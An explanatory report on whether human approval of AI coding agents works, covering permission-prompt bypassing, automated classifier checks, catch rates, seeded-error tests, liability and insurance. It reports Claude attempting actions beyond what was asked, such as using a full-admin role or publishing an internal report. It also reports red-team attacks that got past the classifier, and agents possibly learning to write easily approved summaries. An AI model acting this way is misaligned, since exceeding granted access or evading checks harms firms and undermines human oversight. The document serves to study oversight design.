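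Both accounts could be literally true. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing the code. A rule like this covers AI-assisted changes without mentioning AI, so Amazon could deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more approval for AI-assisted work. This is an inference that Amazon hasn't confirmed.

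More approval might have helped in at least one case. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, according to the same documents, and the outage followed a change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. But AI tools had increased the amount of code engineers produced, and this had already caused problems for ordinary code review. Requiring two reviewers per change would give reviewers even more work.

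Treadwell described the extra friction as temporary and promised "more durable solutions" alongside it, including rule-based and AI-based automatic safeguards. If Amazon kept that promise, its approvers were a stopgap while it built better controls, rather than a substitute for them.

### When users switch the prompts off

Frequent permission prompts can lead users to turn off protection altogether. In Anthropic's usage data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

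Many other users had written standing rules that made the prompts nearly useless. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run any code an agent writes, so their rules allowed almost everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

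These rules may be more dangerous than turning off all prompts, which a user knows she has done. If she instead allows Python because she is tired of approving her own scripts, she may still see prompts for other commands and think she is protected.

Bypassing the prompts loses less protection than it seems to, because people caught few dangerous commands even with the prompts on. If ordinary users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, the overall catch rate falls only to about 10%. The larger risk is to a firm that relies on the prompts and has no other control.

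The usage data don't show why people turned the prompts off. Some may run the agent in a sandbox, where skipping prompts can be sensible, and others may want it to work overnight. There is some testimony that fatigue is a cause. Anthropic says Gusto adopted automated checks because its engineers' fatigue with prompts was pushing them toward bypassing them. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. The engineer Kai Zhou therefore began building his own filter, which used a small AI model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

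### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions that used manual approval with outcomes in those that used automated checks. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

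Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the difference matters. Suppose that both kinds of approval are equally safe, but the safety systems flag more harmless sessions when automated checks are on. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

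| | Manual approval | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all of them flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Flagging rates might differ because sessions with automated checks may contain more actions that could trigger a flag. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in these sessions as it did under the old default. Longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do real harm, so comparing whole sessions would understate the benefit of automated checks.

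Users also chose their kind of approval. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, normally relies on automated checks but verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes can be serious, and manual approval will look worse than it is. To separate the effect of the checks from the effect of these choices, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to manual or automated approval.

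In about one in 16 of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, even though a person was supposed to approve its actions. Some of these actions may have run without a prompt because a standing rule already allowed them.

### Automated checks become the default

Anthropic introduced automated checks for Claude Code as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made them available to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August they became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting.

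At first, large business customers and customers using Claude through cloud providers had to opt in to automated checks. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, but the change came only with version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates an earlier version, 2.1.278, to 19 September. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed automated checks as the default on every plan and with every provider, for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Administrators can turn the checks off.

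There are two main exceptions. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also start with manual prompts. Perhaps Anthropic expects regulated firms to want a person's approval on record, which would be a presence benefit. There could also be a technical reason, such as limits on where the automated check may process patient data.

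Users still have to approve some actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. She sees fewer prompts this way, and a larger share of them concern something dangerous, which should help her pay attention. But she may also be impatient to finish a task that keeps stalling. No one seems to have published how often users catch dangerous actions at these prompts.

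The automated check has weaknesses too. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. Trajectory Labs ran another test, trying to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions. No attempt succeeded with the check on, but only about two in 2,160 (0.09%) succeeded with permission checks off. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, the test provides little evidence of how much the check adds.

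A firm that replaces the human approver with a classifier could therefore repeat its mistake, giving an agent broad permissions because it expects the classifier to catch errors. Anthropic describes three actions that such a classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the third, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Claude apparently had enough access to attempt all three actions, so only the classifier prevented the damage.

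### Do approvers lose the skill to review?

Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up the argument that approvers lose skill through lack of practice. Their paper reviews other research and contains no new data.

Some of that research concerns experienced developers who supervise coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts don't prove that the developers had lost any skill, since they might still have found an error if they had read the code line by line.

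More direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. When these doctors used AI, they still searched the images themselves. Someone who only clicks "approve" practises even less, but no comparable study has followed approvers of AI agents.

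An approver's loss of skill does little immediate damage if they weren't really reviewing anything. It matters when the agent does something unfamiliar, or an automated check fails, and nobody on the firm's staff can take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make future agents worse. Developers may count approvals as successes when they train or evaluate a system. If a nominal approver catches five of every 100 errors, the other 95 enter the data as successes. An agent trained on such data could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work behind them is sound.

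Mitchell and colleagues argue for this loop but don't demonstrate it, and they call it potential. They also mention that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct AI, but it would also reduce the effect of careless approvals on training.

### Where human review still helps

Human review sometimes prevents serious harm. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer rejected a harmful change that an agent had proposed, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

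Anthropic still advises people to personally review Claude's actions that involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some users, including Kunsman, do something similar without being told to. Vorwerck also describes Zhou, who uses automated checks for all his own coding but reads every comment Claude drafts on a colleague's work before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set the automated check not to approve messages to other people. All three have chosen to review a few kinds of action where they know what the result should look like and would have to answer for a mistake.

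This advice is compatible with the low catch rates in Anthropic's own experiment. Suppose one production change in 1,000 is dangerous, each dangerous change would do $1 million of harm, and the classifier misses 11% of them. That leaves $110 of expected harm per change. If five minutes of an engineer's time costs $10, her review is worthwhile for society if she catches more than about 9% of what the classifier misses. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so an engineer who reviewed no better than they did would prevent at most about $5.50 of expected harm per change.

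## Tying the rewards to real review

Human review may be worth an engineer's time if she catches 10% of the dangerous changes that a classifier misses, but may not be if she catches only 5%. Insurers, regulators and customers usually can't tell how many a firm's engineer catches, so they reward the firm equally in both cases. Firms would review changes more carefully if these rewards rose with the catch rate.

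In the simple model, a firm that pays for a tenth of the harm wants no real review, however large the presence benefit. If the benefit were instead $8 times the catch rate, an approver who caught 40% of errors would bring in $3.20 per decision. The firm would then want 2.8 minutes of review, the same as if it paid for half the harm. But somebody would have to measure the catch rate, and the firm would have a reason to inflate it.

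### Planted errors

Many airports already measure catch rates. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the image was planted. The EU requires extra training for screeners who catch too few planted images, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

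Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in these tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images. The images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch.

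A firm could test an approver in the same way, by planting 30 errors among her real cases. If she catches 80% of errors, she should find about 24, and her measured catch rate would have a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 7 percentage points. If she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, she should find about four. With a pass mark of 15, chance would produce the wrong result at either catch rate less than once in 10,000 tests.

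With one seed per 200 cases, a test of 30 seeds takes 6,000 cases. An approver who spends 5.5 minutes on each case needs 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks. One who clicks after six seconds finishes in ten hours, so the firm would identify its worst approvers first. It may not need all 30 seeds to do so, since someone who really catches 80% of them would miss all of the first five only about three times in 10,000.

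Thirty planted errors are too few to rank good approvers. More than a fifth of the time, someone who catches 70% of errors would score at least as well as someone who catches 80%. At the airport, it took about 100 images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Raising that share to 80%, which Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, took 214 images on average.

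An approver who rejects everything catches every seed, so the firm also has to count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a standard measure that combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

An approver's score, *d′*, is *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs wrongly rejected), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. An approver who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs scores about 2.5. One who rejects 80% of everything at random also catches 80% of errors, but scores zero. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of the first approver's score is about 0.25.

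Seeded errors may also improve the review they are used to measure. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, adding one seed per 200 cases gives the approver six times as many errors to find, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Her score therefore reflects how well she reviews with seeds present, and she may do worse if the firm stops planting them.

The extra cases add only 0.5% to the approver's workload. Creating realistic errors to plant probably costs more, though at $50 each they would add only 25 cents per case. The firm must also keep a planted error from taking effect if the approver lets it through. Anthropic did this by changing only the command shown on the screen, but a firm that plants a wrong loan refusal has to make sure no real applicant receives it.

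A firm could game the test by warning its approvers, reusing old seeds or choosing easy ones. Scores could also mislead without any cheating. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some airport test images look artificial. Buser and colleagues found that scores at one airport rose over four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

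The kinds of errors a firm plants also matter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Seven errors, all omissions, were missed by every system. Human approvers may have different weaknesses, but a firm that plants only false statements won't find out whether its approvers notice missing information. An outside auditor should therefore choose which errors to plant and when.

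Firms may avoid the test because a bad result could hurt them in court. A legislature might therefore have to make the test compulsory, or keep the results out of lawsuits when the firm promptly fixes the problem. The second option would encourage honest tests, but it would also deprive injured people of useful evidence.

### Review times, audits and caps

Logging how long approvers spend on each case is much cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when an agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A very short time can show that nobody read the file, but if the firm's insurance premium depended on the log, approvers could leave files open while they did something else. They may also object to being monitored, since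 their employer could use the data against them.

Audits can find the real errors that approvers let through, as long as auditors check approvals as well as rejections. If they check only rejections, an approver can avoid criticism by approving everything. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and an auditor thoroughly checks 1,000 approved outputs. She should find about two errors if the approver catches 80%, and nine or ten if the approver catches 5%. At 5.5 minutes per output, the audit takes 92 hours, while approvers spend less than three hours reviewing 30 seeded errors. But audits find real errors, so a few could show whether the seeded ones are realistic.

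American rules for cervical smear tests combine audits with a cap on volume. Laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the slides that a screener has reported as negative, including some from higher-risk patients. A supervisor uses the results to set each screener's daily limit and reconsiders the limit at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. This maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", according to the rule as quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional society for laboratory staff. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, has proposed state standards that would allow at most 80 gynecologic slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or one every six minutes.

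Machines that help with screening have created pressure to raise these caps. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for the first such device in 2003, which leaves 2.4 minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. A research summary, also in CAP Today, concludes that faster screening cancels out the accuracy gained from the imaging technology. A firm that gives its approvers an AI assistant and then doubles their quota could lose the benefit in the same way.

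A cap also doesn't make an approver use the time she has. She may rush through her cases and take a long break, or a colleague may sign under her name. Limits on continuous work rest on weaker evidence than daily caps. The EU lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

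### When a glance doesn't count

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already doesn't count a glance as human review. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who studies the candidates that software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections to be the software's decisions alone. Most of the employers it examined thought their managers were making the decisions, but the ICO often found signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

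Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), applies its criteria to every decision, so a firm can't meet them by spot-checking. It advises firms to record how the human was involved but sets no minimum time for the review. The final version had apparently not been published by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

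A legislature could add a presumption that a very short review was no review. If reading the shortest file takes 40 seconds, a court would treat a ten-second approval as an automated decision unless the firm proved otherwise. The firm could do so by showing that its approvers do well at catching seeded errors, or that the case was obvious, such as an application with no signature. Firms could respond by making approvers wait 41 seconds, and they would still keep about nine-tenths of the time they save by using six-second clicks instead of 5.5-minute reviews. But a firm that has to pay approvers for those 41 seconds anyway has less reason to stop them from reading.

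### Liability and protection for approvers

A firm would have less use for a scapegoat if it had to compensate victims no matter who approved the decision. The ICO has taken a similar position on personal data, saying that companies remain responsible for protecting it even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A broader rule could cover approvers whom vicarious liability misses, such as a hospital's independent radiologists. In the model, an approver who cut the firm's share of the harm from half to a tenth was worth $8 per decision. Under this rule, her approval would no longer reduce the firm's share, so the firm would lose that $8 benefit and 2.8 minutes of review would again be worth the cost.

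In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that pays for all the harm keeps enough skilled staff to catch 50% of errors when its automated checker first fails, while one that pays for 30% of the harm catches only 23%. Firms could evade the rule by moving their AI operations into a subsidiary with no money, so the rule would also have to make insurance compulsory.

The rule would also do little for an approver whose manager punishes her for rejecting outputs. The ICO wrote that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the AI, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A firm could give reviewers this confidence by removing rejections from its productivity figures and letting a rejection stand unless a second person gives written reasons for reversing it. Mitchell and colleagues add that approvers shouldn't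 benefit from approving the output. Managers could still punish approvers informally, for instance by denying them promotions. Approvers might also reject too much, but audits would catch that.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks firms to give reviewers manageable caseloads and to log each override with the reasons for it. The log could discourage overrides if approvals need no explanation, because approving would be even easier than rejecting. A firm could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which resembles a test with seeded errors.

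### Checklists or tests?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a firm meets the EU AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

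Checklists require few resources, but a firm can pass one with a nominal approver. Tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need experts, and their results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Tests also need a right answer to compare decisions against, which may not exist for questions such as fairness. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

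That order is risky, because a nominal approver may produce a perfectly clear checklist. Deciding by volume and stakes would be safer. A firm that makes 500 decisions a year and plants one error per 200 cases would need 12 years to plant 30 errors, so a checklist may be all it can manage. But the developer could test its approval screen across many small customers and publish the catch rates. A large insurer or bank can test its own approvers.

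Regulators already test people in other dangerous jobs. Operators of American nuclear reactors must take an operating test every year and practise handling abnormal events. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

Current technical standards for AI require much less. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. All four require or recommend reliability testing, but only AIUC-1 sets scores a firm must reach, and those scores are for the AI system, not its approvers. European and international standards relevant to human oversight were still in development in 2025, according to Langer and colleagues, and the EU had published none on the subject by October 2026.

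### Insurance priced on results

Trout and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a car has brakes and asking how far it travels before it stops. Most underwriters still ask whether a firm has human review, which is like asking whether the car has brakes. An insurer that asked how many errors the reviewers catch could base the premium on the share that get through. If expected claims without review were $10 per decision and reviewers caught 40% of errors, it would charge $6.

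This premium would be unreliable if it were based on testing one approver with 30 seeds, because its standard error would be about 90 cents. But an insurer needs only the average for the whole firm, and testing 20 approvers with 30 seeds each would reduce the standard error to about 20 cents.

The insurer should measure the AI's error rate along with the catch rate. A firm whose AI errs 1% of the time and whose approvers catch 80% of the errors lets through 20 errors per 10,000 decisions. A firm with no approvers and an AI that errs 0.1% of the time lets through only 10. A discount based only on the catch rate would reward the first firm for keeping worse software.

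Fire insurance offers a precedent. American insurers use a schedule that scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire departments' equipment and training, their water supply and their emergency communications. Property owners in communities with better scores pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for AI agents, and an insurer could add the results of seeded-error tests to it.

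A firm could use its best approvers for the test and cheaper ones for the rest of the year. To prevent this, the insurer could plant errors at random throughout the policy period and raise the deductible if the catch rate fell. Insurers would probably test only large customers at first because of the cost, and an insurer that required the tests might lose business to competitors that only ask whether a human is involved.

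### Fewer approvals

A firm can also get more real review from the same people by asking them to approve fewer actions. Suppose an engineer has an hour a day to review an agent that takes 1,000 actions. If she reviews them all, she has 3.6 seconds for each and, on the model's catch-rate curve, stops about 1% of errors. If she reviews only the 20 most serious, she has three minutes for each and stops 42% of the errors among them. This prevents more harm as long as those 20 actions account for more than about 3% of the total harm.

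The 20 should be actions that the firm can't undo or that could do great damage, such as large payments and deletions without a backup. Trout and colleagues also describe a "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. A firm that can't avoid giving an agent all three could require approval whenever the agent uses the third.

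Automated checks can cover the other 980 actions, and several checks may work better than one. In Litvak's experiment, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also increase with each added check.

The agent's small steps can still combine into something harmful, as they did in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the approver all the changes together. The approver could also record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Firms could get around a rule based on stakes by splitting one large payment into ten small ones, so the threshold should apply to the total.

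### Would firms drop human review?

The main objection to stricter tests is that firms may respond by removing their approvers. In the model, a firm that pays for a tenth of the harm would keep a real approver only if the presence benefit exceeded about $4.35 per decision. British employers can already choose to drop review. The ICO expects them either to make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions, such as letting candidates contest the result. Many have evidently chosen automation. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals reported fully automated rejections.

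How much this matters depends on how good the approvers were. Suppose a strict test leads some firms to introduce 5.5-minute reviews and the rest to drop review. The table shows the errors that get through per 10,000 decisions, and the share of firms that must improve for the total to fall:

| Review before the test | Errors before | If the firm improves | If the firm drops review | Share of firms that must improve |
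|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-second click | 98 | 40 | 100 | over 3% |
| 2.8 minutes | 60 | 40 | 100 | over 67% |

Dropping a nominal approver therefore reduces safety by almost nothing, and may prevent harm if the firm then buys an automated check it had thought unnecessary. But losing a mediocre reviewer who does check the work can do serious damage, especially if she has information the software lacks, as the child maltreatment hotline's staff did. This is a good reason to raise rewards gradually with the catch rate instead of setting one high pass mark. A firm whose approvers catch 40% of errors would then keep part of the reward and could earn more by improving.

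An approver may also be useful as a backup if the automated check fails, but only if she stays in practice. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It decides that practice for its staff is not worthwhile, so they catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% while it works and 75% when it first fails. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need few or no skilled reviewers in reserve if it has a second checker, can safely delay its decisions or can suspend the service. A lender can usually wait a day for its checker to work again, but a hospital often can't.
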